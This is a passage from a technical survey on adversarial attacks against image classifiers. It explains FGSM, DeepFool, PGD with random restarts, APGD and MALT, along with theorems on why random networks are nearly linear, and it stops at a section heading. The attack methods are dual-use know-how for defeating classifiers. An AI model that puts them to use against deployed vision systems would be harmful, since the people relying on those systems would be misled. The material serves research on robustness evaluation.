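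In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) made a different correction, which accounts for the size of the weights. Networks usually start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the scores stable, so the effect of the sign perturbation grows as $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. For normally distributed weights and a budget of 8/255, the score of one such unit changes by about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 9.7 for a 224×224 colour image, although its typical clean score is at most 1 in both cases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for many standard architectures before training, and in their experiments it persisted after training.

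The two results are compatible. Enlarging a digit repeats the same pattern over more pixels, so if the weights match the pattern, the clean score grows along with the change caused by the perturbation. With random weights, the pixels' contributions to the clean score largely cancel, but the changes caused by the sign perturbation all add up. High dimension therefore makes a linear classifier fragile only if its weights are poorly aligned with the images.

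*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still repeats this explanation when introducing FGSM, but tests done since it was first proposed count against its strong form. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from the original input to its FGSM image crosses many linear pieces, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

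### The smallest perturbation, and DeepFool

FGSM fixes the budget and looks for the largest rise in the loss. An attacker can also ask for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Write $g_j = f_c - f_j$ for the lead of the predicted class over rival $j$. The linear estimate treats the network as a linear classifier whose weight differences are the gradients $\nabla g_j(x)$, so the earlier formula for a linear classifier's radius gives

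$$r_{\text{lin}}(x) = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q}.$$

For the 2-norm, the perturbation that reaches the estimated boundary is $-g_j\,\nabla g_j/\|\nabla g_j\|_2^2$. For the maximum norm, the perturbation moves each coordinate by $r_{\text{lin}}$ in the direction opposite to the sign of that coordinate of $\nabla g_j$.

A real network may still predict the original class at that point. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) recomputes the logits and gradients after each step and steps again until the predicted class changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method, which finds where a function is zero by following its tangent. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

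Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on GoogLeNet, the 2-norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's, against 4.7% for FGSM. This measure puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM doesn't try to keep the 2-norm small. In the maximum norm, FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's on four smaller networks. Part of this gap arises because FGSM used one budget for all images, large enough to misclassify 90% of them, whereas DeepFool stopped separately for each image.

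DeepFool can overestimate the radius, as the two-input network from the previous section shows. The network's margin is $1 - 0.5a + 0.1b - 4\max(0, a+b-0.1)$, and its true radius in the 2-norm is 0.235. From the clean input, DeepFool's first 2-norm step goes to $(1.92, -0.38)$, a distance of 1.96. The ReLU unit is active at that point and the margin is −5.75, so the algorithm stops. A search back along the same line reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.384. Most of the excess was therefore overshoot, and the rest arose because the line does not point towards the nearest boundary point.

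Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured both faults on a CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool's perturbations typically still changed the network's prediction after being shrunk by several per cent. Many were also far from perpendicular to the boundary, although the shortest path to a smooth boundary must be perpendicular to it. To correct this, they project the perturbation onto the gradient at the point DeepFool has reached, then continue from there. In the two-input example, projecting at the boundary point gives the true radius, 0.235, because the boundary is straight there. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32.

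DeepFool does worse on the two-input network in the maximum norm. Its first step is as long as the previous section's estimate of the radius, which is ten times the true radius, and ends at $(5/3, -5/3)$, where the margin is exactly zero. The step has no overshoot to trim, and recalculating the gradient there doesn't help because it is unchanged.

### Keeping pixels within their limits

The perturbed input should also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. FGSM handles this by clipping, which sets any value outside the range to the nearest limit. The clipped input is still optimal for the linearised problem, because under a maximum-norm budget each coordinate has its own allowed interval, and the clipped value is the best end of that interval for the linear estimate.

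If the smallest perturbation is computed without pixel limits and then clipped, it can be too small to overcome the lead. Suppose that the lead is 0.7, its gradient is $(3, -4)$, and the pixels are 0.05 and 0.5. Without limits, the smallest maximum-norm perturbation is $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The first pixel can fall only by 0.05, so clipping reduces the estimated drop in the lead to $0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55$. To reach the required 0.7, the second pixel must rise by 0.1375 instead of 0.1.

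Hein and Andriushchenko solve the linearised problem with these limits included. For the maximum norm, every pixel moves by $t$ in the direction that lowers the estimated margin, or as far as its limit allows. The estimated drop is piecewise linear in $t$, and its slope falls each time a pixel reaches its limit. The algorithm sorts the $d$ values of $t$ at which pixels reach their limits, goes through them until the drop is large enough, and solves one linear equation for the exact $t$. Sorting dominates the running time, which grows as $d \log d$. The 2-norm needs the same kind of search, but each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. For the 1-norm, the algorithm moves the pixels with the steepest gradients to their limits first. If the drop is too small even with every pixel at its limit, no valid image reaches the estimated boundary.

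The solution is exact for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it may fall short of the real boundary or go well past it. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore replaced the required drop with an adjustable target. They used binary search to find a point on the real boundary, running the network at each candidate. The distances to these points gave upper bounds on the radius, which they compared with their guaranteed lower bounds. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, later solved the same limited problem at every step of an iterative attack. Unlike DeepFool, their attack keeps pulling the search back towards the original image.

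### Wrong size and wrong direction

Binary search corrects how far the attack goes, but apart from the bending that pixel limits cause, it leaves the direction as the first gradient set it. The linear estimate can be wrong about either. Let $\hat\delta$ be the perturbation that it rates as the worst. The lowest margin within the budget is then

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} g(x+\delta) = \big[g(x) + \langle \nabla g(x), \hat\delta\rangle\big] + e_{\text{size}} - e_{\text{dir}}.$$

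The size error $e_{\text{size}}$ is the true margin at $x+\hat\delta$ minus the predicted margin there. The direction error $e_{\text{dir}}$ is the true margin at $x+\hat\delta$ minus the lowest margin in the allowed set, so it is never negative.

In the two-input network with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, the linear estimate is exact at the FGSM point, so the size error is zero. The margin there is still 1.94 above its lowest value, and this direction error alone decides whether the attack succeeds. Now change a single sign in the network, so that the term $+0.1b$ becomes $-0.1b$:

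| Term in $b$ | FGSM goes to | Predicted margin | True margin there | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+0.1b$ | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.82 | 0.82 | −1.12 |
| $-0.1b$ | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.82 | −1.18 | −1.18 |

The predicted margin is the same in both networks. In the second network, the prediction is wrong by 2.00, but FGSM still finds the worst perturbation in the square. A successful FGSM attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is linear. Nor does an accurate prediction at the FGSM point give more than weak evidence that the network is safe.

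Running the network once at $x+\hat\delta$ reveals the size error. The direction error is harder to find because it depends on points that the attack never visited. Increasing $\epsilon$ doesn't always make up for the direction error. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get every image misclassified with FGSM, even with a very large $\epsilon$.

A stronger attack gives a lower bound on the direction error. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) compared the average losses that PGD and FGSM reached on a network as it trained on FGSM examples. The PGD loss was at most 1.05 times the FGSM loss until training suddenly broke down. An average can hide large errors on individual images, and PGD may also miss the worst perturbation.

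### When FGSM is optimal

If the loss gradient is constant over the allowed set, both errors are zero and FGSM is optimal, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note. The direction is still right under the weaker condition that each coordinate of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the set.

The path integral gives a short proof. For any allowed perturbation $\delta$, each coordinate on the straight line from $x+\delta$ to the FGSM point either stays fixed or moves in the direction of its gradient's sign, because the FGSM point is at the end of every coordinate's interval. If the gradient's signs are the same throughout the allowed region, no coordinate contributes negatively to the slope anywhere on the line, so the loss is at least as high at the FGSM point as at $x+\delta$. This holds however much the gradient's size varies, so the predicted rise in loss can still be arbitrarily wrong.

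When the ReLU unit switches on in the first small network, the margin's gradient changes from $(-0.5, 0.1)$ to $(-4.5, -3.9)$, so the sign for $b$ flips. In the second network, it changes from $(-0.5, -0.1)$ to $(-4.5, -4.1)$, and both signs stay the same. Constant signs don't guarantee that the 2-norm attack is optimal, because its direction also depends on the relative sizes of the gradient's coordinates. The attack is optimal if the gradient's direction is constant throughout the ball, even if its length varies.

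With thousands of coordinates, some signs will almost certainly change within the budget. FGSM may still succeed, because it needs only a misclassified point, not the worst one. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports that, on standard networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, knowing the correct signs for only the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradients was enough to misclassify about 70% of the images. The budgets were large, at 0.3 for MNIST and 12/255 for CIFAR-10. Coordinates with small gradients can also matter. In the first two-input network, $b$ has a fifth of the slope of $a$ at the clean input, yet the sign for $b$ determines whether the attack works.

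## How close to linear trained and random networks are

FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean image staying roughly accurate throughout the perturbation budget. In trained networks, the gradient can change a lot between the clean image and the FGSM image. But for networks with random weights, proofs show that it hardly changes over the distance needed to change the prediction, so a single gradient step is enough.

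### Linear pieces on the way to the FGSM image

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples with ExactLine, their algorithm that splits a line segment into pieces on which the network is linear. They drew segments from test images to FGSM images that the network misclassified, and to random perturbations of equal size. They then divided the number of pieces on each segment by its length. The segment from an image to its FGSM version would be a single piece if both lay in the same linear region, but for one photograph of a bird it had 213 pieces per unit of length, compared with 129 for the segment to the random perturbation.

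They repeated this for networks trained normally, with PGD, or with DiffAI, which trains on a computed bound covering every allowed perturbation. The table shows how many times denser the pieces were in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Each entry gives the median over images, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 (0.99 to 1.76) | 1.78 (1.60 to 2.02) |
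| PGD | 1.22 (0.97 to 1.51) | 1.84 (1.65 to 2.10) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.38) | 1.67 (1.47 to 2.03) |

On CIFAR-10, the FGSM direction was clearly more broken up than the other direction. The difference was smaller on MNIST and disappeared for the DiffAI network.

A function with many linear pieces can still be close to linear, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged this, noting that the linear explanation only needs the gradient to be reasonably constant. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every other piece of the segment, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was over 250%. If the error is the length of the difference between the two gradients divided by the length of the original gradient, reversing a gradient gives an error of 200%.

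Yet all of these FGSM images had changed the prediction. The starting gradient can be very inaccurate along the rest of the path and still give a harmful direction. In the second two-input network of the previous section, the one with the term $-0.1b$, the average error by the same measure is about 925%, but FGSM still finds the worst perturbation. The 250% figure is strong evidence against using the starting gradient to predict how much the loss will rise, but much weaker evidence against using it to choose a direction.

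Networks trained for robustness usually had fewer pieces. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had 3.4 times as many pieces towards the FGSM image as the DiffAI network at the median. For a quarter of the images, the ratio was about five or more. The ordinary network had 1.5 times as many pieces as the PGD network. On MNIST, the ratio was 3.05 for DiffAI but 0.88 for PGD, so the PGD network had slightly more pieces than the ordinary one. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear, which fits three of these four comparisons. They left open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

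### One gradient step on a random network

The theorems in favour of linearity concern networks as they are before training, when all the weights are random. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\, \psi(\langle w_\ell, x\rangle).$$

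Here $k$ is the number of hidden units and $\psi$ is the activation function. Each weight vector $w_\ell$ has $d$ independent, normally distributed entries with variance $1/d$, so its length is close to 1. Each output weight $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has a 2-norm of $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The sign of $f$ gives the predicted class, so $|f|$ serves as the margin.

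They proved that, for any fixed input, one step along the gradient almost certainly changes the sign of $f$. The step's length stays below a constant as $d$ grows, so relative to the input's length it shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. For a smooth activation function, the theorem requires the number of units to be less than exponential in $d$. For ReLU, it also requires more units than input dimensions, by a factor of about $\log^2 d$. An earlier theorem by Daniely and Schacham covered only ReLU networks with far fewer units than dimensions, and needed many gradient steps.

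The proof for smooth activations compares the margin with the gradient and the curvature. The value $f(x)$ is a sum of $k$ terms of size about $1/\sqrt k$ with random signs. Most of the sum cancels, leaving a total of about 1 for any $k$. The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\, \psi'(\langle w_\ell, x\rangle)\, w_\ell,$$

a sum of $k$ vectors of length about $1/\sqrt k$, again with random signs, and its length is also about 1. The linear estimate therefore places the decision boundary at a distance of about $|f|/\|\nabla f\|_2$, roughly 1, although the input itself has length $\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 1.8% of the input's length.

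It remains to show that the gradient is still accurate at that distance. The curvature of $f$ in a fixed direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\, \psi''(\langle w_\ell, x\rangle)\,\langle w_\ell, u\rangle^2.$$

A random weight vector is nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction $u$, so $\langle w_\ell, u\rangle^2$ is only about $1/d$. The random signs cancel as before, and the curvature along $u$ is also about $1/d$. Some directions have higher curvature, so Bubeck and colleagues cover the sphere of directions with a fine grid and add up the probabilities that each grid point has high curvature. This raises the bound to about $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. Over a step of length 1, the gradient therefore changes by a fraction of at most about $1/\sqrt d$, which is small when $d$ is large.

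The path integral turns this into a statement about $f$. Let $\eta$ be the change that the linear estimate predicts for a step along the gradient. Let $\rho$ be the largest change in the gradient within that step's length, relative to the gradient at $x$. Then

$$\left| f(x+\delta) - \big(f(x)+\eta\big) \right| \le |\eta|\,\rho, \qquad \delta = \frac{\eta\,\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}.$$

Suppose the attacker chooses $\eta = -2f(x)$, twice the change needed to reach the boundary. The linear estimate predicts a new value of $-f(x)$, with an error of at most $2\rho|f(x)|$, so the sign changes whenever $\rho$ is below one half. If the attacker aims for $M$ times the required change, the inequality guarantees success for any $\rho$ below $1 - 1/M$, although $\rho$ itself usually grows with the step. A one-step attack that aims past the boundary can therefore succeed even when the linear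 estimate is poor. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since attacks on trained networks also succeeded with the 250% errors, which are far larger than it allows for any $M$.

Bubeck and colleagues tested the result on 100 random networks of each size, with 100 random inputs per network. With one hidden layer and both $d$ and $k$ above 50, a single step changed the sign every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached 100%, but needed larger $d$ and $k$.

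For ReLU networks, the attacker does not need to know the input. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the direction $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, which is the same for every $x$, can replace the gradient. About half the units are on at any given input, so this direction has a cosine of about 0.7 with the gradient. By the linear estimate, a step along it has to be about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

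### Many pieces, nearly one slope

The curvature argument fails for ReLU, which bends only at kinks. Bubeck and colleagues instead bound the number of units that switch on or off during the step. A similar rough calculation shows how a network can have many linear pieces and still be almost linear.

Suppose the input $x$ to a random ReLU network moves a distance of 1 at right angles to $x$, in a direction that does not depend on the weights. Each unit switches on or off with probability $\arctan(1/\sqrt d)/\pi$, which is 0.57% for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image ($d = 3072$). In a network with $k = 10{,}000$ units, about 57 switch, so the segment has about 58 linear pieces. Each switch adds or removes a vector of length about $1/\sqrt k = 0.01$ from the gradient. Because the signs are random, the total change is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{57} \approx 0.076$, or about 11% of the gradient's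 length of 0.71.

With a million units, the segment has about 5,700 pieces, and the gradient still changes by 11%. The number of pieces grows in proportion to the number of units, but each kink becomes proportionally weaker. Counting pieces therefore cannot determine how linear a network is, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison of gradients is more informative than their count of pieces.

A perturbation that moves every coordinate by 8/255 is about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image's length if a typical pixel value is 0.5. In a random two-layer ReLU network, a step of that relative size changes the gradient by about 20%, less than a tenth of the change measured in trained networks. Some of the difference may come from depth, and some from the FGSM direction, which depends on the weights.

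### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers. The narrowest layer may be much narrower than the widest, as long as its width exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Narrow layers help in the proof because, after one, the set of inputs near $x$ has at most as many dimensions as the layer has units, so a much smaller grid can cover it.

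The constants get worse with every layer, and the result fails for very deep networks. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network whose depth grows as a suitable power of $d$ computes an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, because its output barely changes with the input.

Both theorems limit how wide the network can be, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu (2022) showed in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that they are not. The earlier proofs control the gradient throughout a ball around $x$, whereas Montanari and Wu prove only that the function is nearly linear along the one line that a one-step attack follows.

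The output along the line is hard to describe because the line follows the gradient, which depends on the random weights. The analysis splits the first-layer weights into a part along $x$ and a part orthogonal to $x$. These parts are independent when the weights are normally distributed. The activations at $x$ depend only on the first part, so one can hold those activations fixed and treat the orthogonal part as freshly drawn. The distribution of the output after the step then follows from averages over the units.

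Image classifiers are often convolutional, meaning that each layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Sharing weights removes much of the independence that the arguments above rely on. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but the proof gave no way to find them and did not achieve the smallest possible distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) supplied both a way to find them and the smallest possible distance. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step of bounded length changes the prediction. If most of the input's coordinates are not close to zero, the distance is of order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

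No general result of this kind could be much stronger, because a typical input to a linear classifier with random weights lies at about that distance from the boundary.

Daniely and Mehalel's argument follows the same outline as the two-layer proof. Suppose that $|f(x)|$ is at most $a$, that the gradient's length at $x$ is at least $C$, and that the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$. The gradient's length is then at least $2C/3$ throughout that ball. Following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ changes $f$ by at least $4a/3$, which is more than enough to change its sign. Proving the same for a single straight step takes further work. The new part of the proof is a bound on how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into frequencies, as in Fourier analysis. The layer acts on each frequency separately,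 so they can apply standard results on random matrices to many small problems instead of one large one.

| Theorem | Network | Activation | Condition on width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers | Smooth, or ReLU | Less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also somewhat larger than $d$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed depth | ReLU | Narrowest layer above a power of the widest layer's logarithm |
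| Montanari and Wu | Two or more layers | Continuous, with slope growing at most polynomially | No upper limit |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Twice differentiable, so not ReLU | Must not grow much from layer to layer |

All four theorems measure perturbations in the 2-norm and consider one fixed input, with the probability taken over the random weights.

### Choosing target classes with the linear estimate

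Even if a network were only linear enough to compare classes, that would help an attacker choose a target. Many strong attacks push the image towards one wrong class, and trying all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take too long. AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings, targets the nine wrong classes with the largest logits. But the wrong class with the largest logit may not have the nearest boundary, as in the earlier three-class example.

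*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) ranks the rivals by estimated distance instead. MALT stands for "mesoscopic almost linearity targeting", where "mesoscopic" is Bubeck and colleagues' term for distances that are small compared with $\sqrt d$ but large enough for ReLU units to switch. For each of the 100 rivals with the largest logits, MALT computes the same ratio of lead to gradient norm that DeepFool uses, but only once, at the clean image. It then runs APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, against the nine rivals with the smallest ratios. Errors in the estimated distances don't always change the ranking. For example, the order stays the same if bending makes every boundary half as far away as estimated.

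Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine networks trained for robustness. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on most networks a few more. On four CIFAR-100 networks, robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack, a difference of at most seven images out of 10,000. On five ImageNet networks, it was 0.02 to 0.06 points lower, or one to three images out of 5,000. In two of their ImageNet examples, the successful target class had only the 18th or 52nd largest logit.

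MALT was also about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. In the worst case, AutoAttack takes 9,727 forward and backward passes per image and MALT takes 1,900. The difference comes from leaving out three of AutoAttack's four attacks, one of which takes 5,000 passes alone, so the speedup does not show that networks are nearly linear. Ranking the classes adds 100 passes.

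A fairer test of the linear estimate changes only the attack's targets. Melamed and colleagues did this on one ImageNet network, a Swin-L. Robust accuracy was 59.94% with the nine largest logits as targets and 59.84% with MALT's targets, a difference of five images. Changing the attack's loss function had a larger effect. With MALT's targets, robust accuracy rose to 60.52% when cross-entropy replaced APGD's default loss, which is based on differences between logits. MALT's successes were more concentrated on its top-ranked target, so the linear estimate is informative about which boundary is close, but nine attempts are usually enough to find a vulnerable class with either ranking.

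Melamed and colleagues also measured how far the gradient changes on two of these networks, moving from each test image to the edge of the perturbation budget in 100 small steps. In a random direction, the gradient hardly changed. Along the gradient, each step changed it only slightly, but the changes added up to a larger one. This agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that networks are less linear in harmful directions than in random ones. On the way to an adversarial image, the logits mostly stayed close to the linear estimate. They strayed further from it for an image that AutoAttack had failed to break, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that the network is least linear near such images.

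The average change in the gradient was nearly the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many coordinates. Melamed and colleagues take this as evidence of near-linearity, which should not get worse as the dimension rises. But the perturbations were bounded in the maximum norm, so their 2-norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ and is a fixed fraction of the image's 2-norm at any resolution. The theorems concern steps that shrink relative to the input as the dimension rises, so they do not apply to this comparison.

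### What training does to the random weights

Melamed and colleagues also proved a form of near-linearity for trained networks. Their network has two layers and a smooth activation function whose slope never falls below a positive constant. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, and all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace with far fewer than $d$ dimensions. Under these conditions, the gradient is nearly constant in directions perpendicular to the subspace.

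When the training inputs all lie in a subspace, each training step changes a unit's weight vector by a combination of those inputs, so the part of the weight vector orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value. In those directions the trained network is still a random network, and the argument of Bubeck and colleagues applies almost unchanged. The theorem does not cover perturbations within the subspace, where training has changed the weights. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether trained networks in general keep their initial nearly linear behaviour.

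Adversarial training removes the condition this proof relies on. FGSM images generally lie outside the subspace of the clean images, so training on them also changes the weights in the directions that ordinary training leaves random. The theorems for random weights don't apply either, because the network's weights have been trained to resist a single gradient step. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that networks trained on one-step attacks can become fairly robust to one gradient step but still fail against several, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

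## Why a linearised attack misses, and what stronger attacks find

FGSM can fail on a network that is far from robust, because the gradient at the clean image may point away from the adversarial examples within the budget. This happens for several reasons. Taking more steps helps with some of them, but with others a many-step attack does no better than FGSM.

### More steps

PGD recomputes the gradient after each of many short steps, so it can turn when the gradient turns. Under a maximum-norm budget, each step is

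$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x^t)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ takes any coordinate that has moved by more than $\epsilon$, or has left the range of valid pixel values, and sets it to the nearest allowed value.

A small change to the earlier two-input network shows the benefit. Let the ReLU unit give $a$ twice as much weight as $b$:

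$$g(a,b) = 1 - 0.5a + 0.1b - 4\max(0,\; 2a+b-0.1).$$

With a budget of 0.3, FGSM still goes from the clean input to $(0.3, -0.3)$. The margin there is 0.02, so the predicted class does not change. PGD with steps of 0.06 starts in the same direction, but its second step, to $(0.12, -0.12)$, switches the unit on. The gradient is now $(-8.5, -3.9)$, so PGD starts to raise $b$ instead of lowering it. The predicted class changes at the fourth step. The ninth step reaches $(0.3, 0.3)$, the worst point in the square, where the margin is −2.32.

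The number of steps an attack needs depends on the network. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identify too few steps as one of three common reasons why gradient attacks fail on networks not designed to resist them. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, that grew stronger during training. Its robust accuracy against five-step PGD was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. With 100 steps it fell below 0.1%, so the apparent benefit of weight decay came from stopping the attack early. They also started PGD along the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, which they estimated with two extra gradient computations. With five gradient computations in total, this reduced robust accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%.

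The strength of an attack also depends on its step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress, however many steps remain. Their version, APGD, starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed interval. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. On 32 of 43 networks, APGD on the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD.

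### Random restarts

On the original two-input network, where the unit weights $a$ and $b$ equally, PGD's extra steps don't improve on FGSM. The changes in $a$ and $b$ cancel inside the unit all the way to FGSM's answer, $(0.3, -0.3)$, so the gradient stays constant and PGD stops at the same point. The true worst case is in the steep region, where $a+b$ exceeds 0.1, and the gradient on the flat side gives no information about that region.

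The usual remedy is to start PGD from a random point in the allowed set. If the unit is on at that point, PGD increases both inputs until it reaches the worst case, $(0.3, 0.3)$. If the unit is off, PGD increases $a$ and decreases $b$, so the unit stays off and PGD ends at $(0.3, -0.3)$ again. The successful starting points form a right triangle with legs of length 0.5. Its area is 0.125 and the whole square's is 0.36, so about 35% of uniform random starts lead to the worst case. Ten independent starts all fail with probability $(0.235/0.36)^{10}$, or about 1.4%.

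A random start can be far less likely to succeed when the input has as many coordinates as an image. Let $a$ be the average change over one half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates and $b$ the average over the other half, and keep the same formula for the margin. FGSM still raises the first half and lowers the second. Random changes mostly cancel in an average, so at a uniform random start the standard deviation of $a+b$ is only about 0.006. A start where $a+b$ reaches 0.1 would be 16 standard deviations from the mean, and no realistic number of restarts would produce one.

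Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, but acknowledged that they could not rule out isolated maxima.

That regularity depends on how the network was trained. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined two training penalties that had appeared to make networks robust. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different images. The table gives robust accuracy on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

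| Training | 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a high loss. The penalties had made the loss surface bumpy without removing the adversarial examples. Even the adversarially trained network's accuracy was seven points lower than under the default attack.

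### A loss gradient that rounds to zero

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $-p\,\nabla g$, where $p$ is the probability given to the wrong class. When the network is confident, $p$ is tiny. PGD under a maximum-norm budget uses only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic the size of $p$ would not matter. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the gradient can round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

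*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the logits were 49.218 and −48.582, which gave the wrong class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$. This is below the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number, and the computer rounded it to zero, which made the whole gradient zero. For a similar image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059, the probability was about $10^{-16}$ and the gradient was nonzero.

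On one of these undefended classifiers, a ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 filled and empty bubbles tested. A random start may not help, because the gradient can be zero there too. On a ResNet-20 trained with a wider range of marks, APGD on the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 17% at 4/255, 30% at 8/255 and 65% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. When APGD attacked the logit margin instead, robust accuracy was zero at all three budgets.

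The margin works better because its gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. Attackers usually maximise

$$-f_y + \max_{j\neq y} f_j,$$

often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, which for a correct prediction is minus the margin. Its gradient does still depend on the scale of the logits, so a defence could in principle make it round to zero by shrinking every logit. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and call the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. For the earlier logits of 4, 2.5 and −1, it is −1.5/5 = −0.3, and multiplying all three by ten leaves it unchanged. With only two classes there is no third logit, so the attack on the ballot classifiers used the numerator alone.

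Averaged over the 43 networks, robust accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the CW loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that cross-entropy beat the margin loss on some networks, and that PGD became stronger when it switched from cross-entropy to one of the other losses during a run.

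The second cause that Lee and Chandrakasan found in ordinary networks is a loss near zero. To correct for it, they computed the loss as if the second most likely class were the correct one, and pushed the image towards that class. On a large network for small ImageNet photographs, this cut robust accuracy against FGSM from 19.8% to 3.4%. Uncorrected attacks can also distort comparisons between networks. Making one CIFAR-10 network 16 times as wide seemed to add 10.14 points of robust accuracy against PGD, but the gain shrank to 0.41 points once they corrected the attack for vanishing losses and kinks in the network.

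### The wrong rival class

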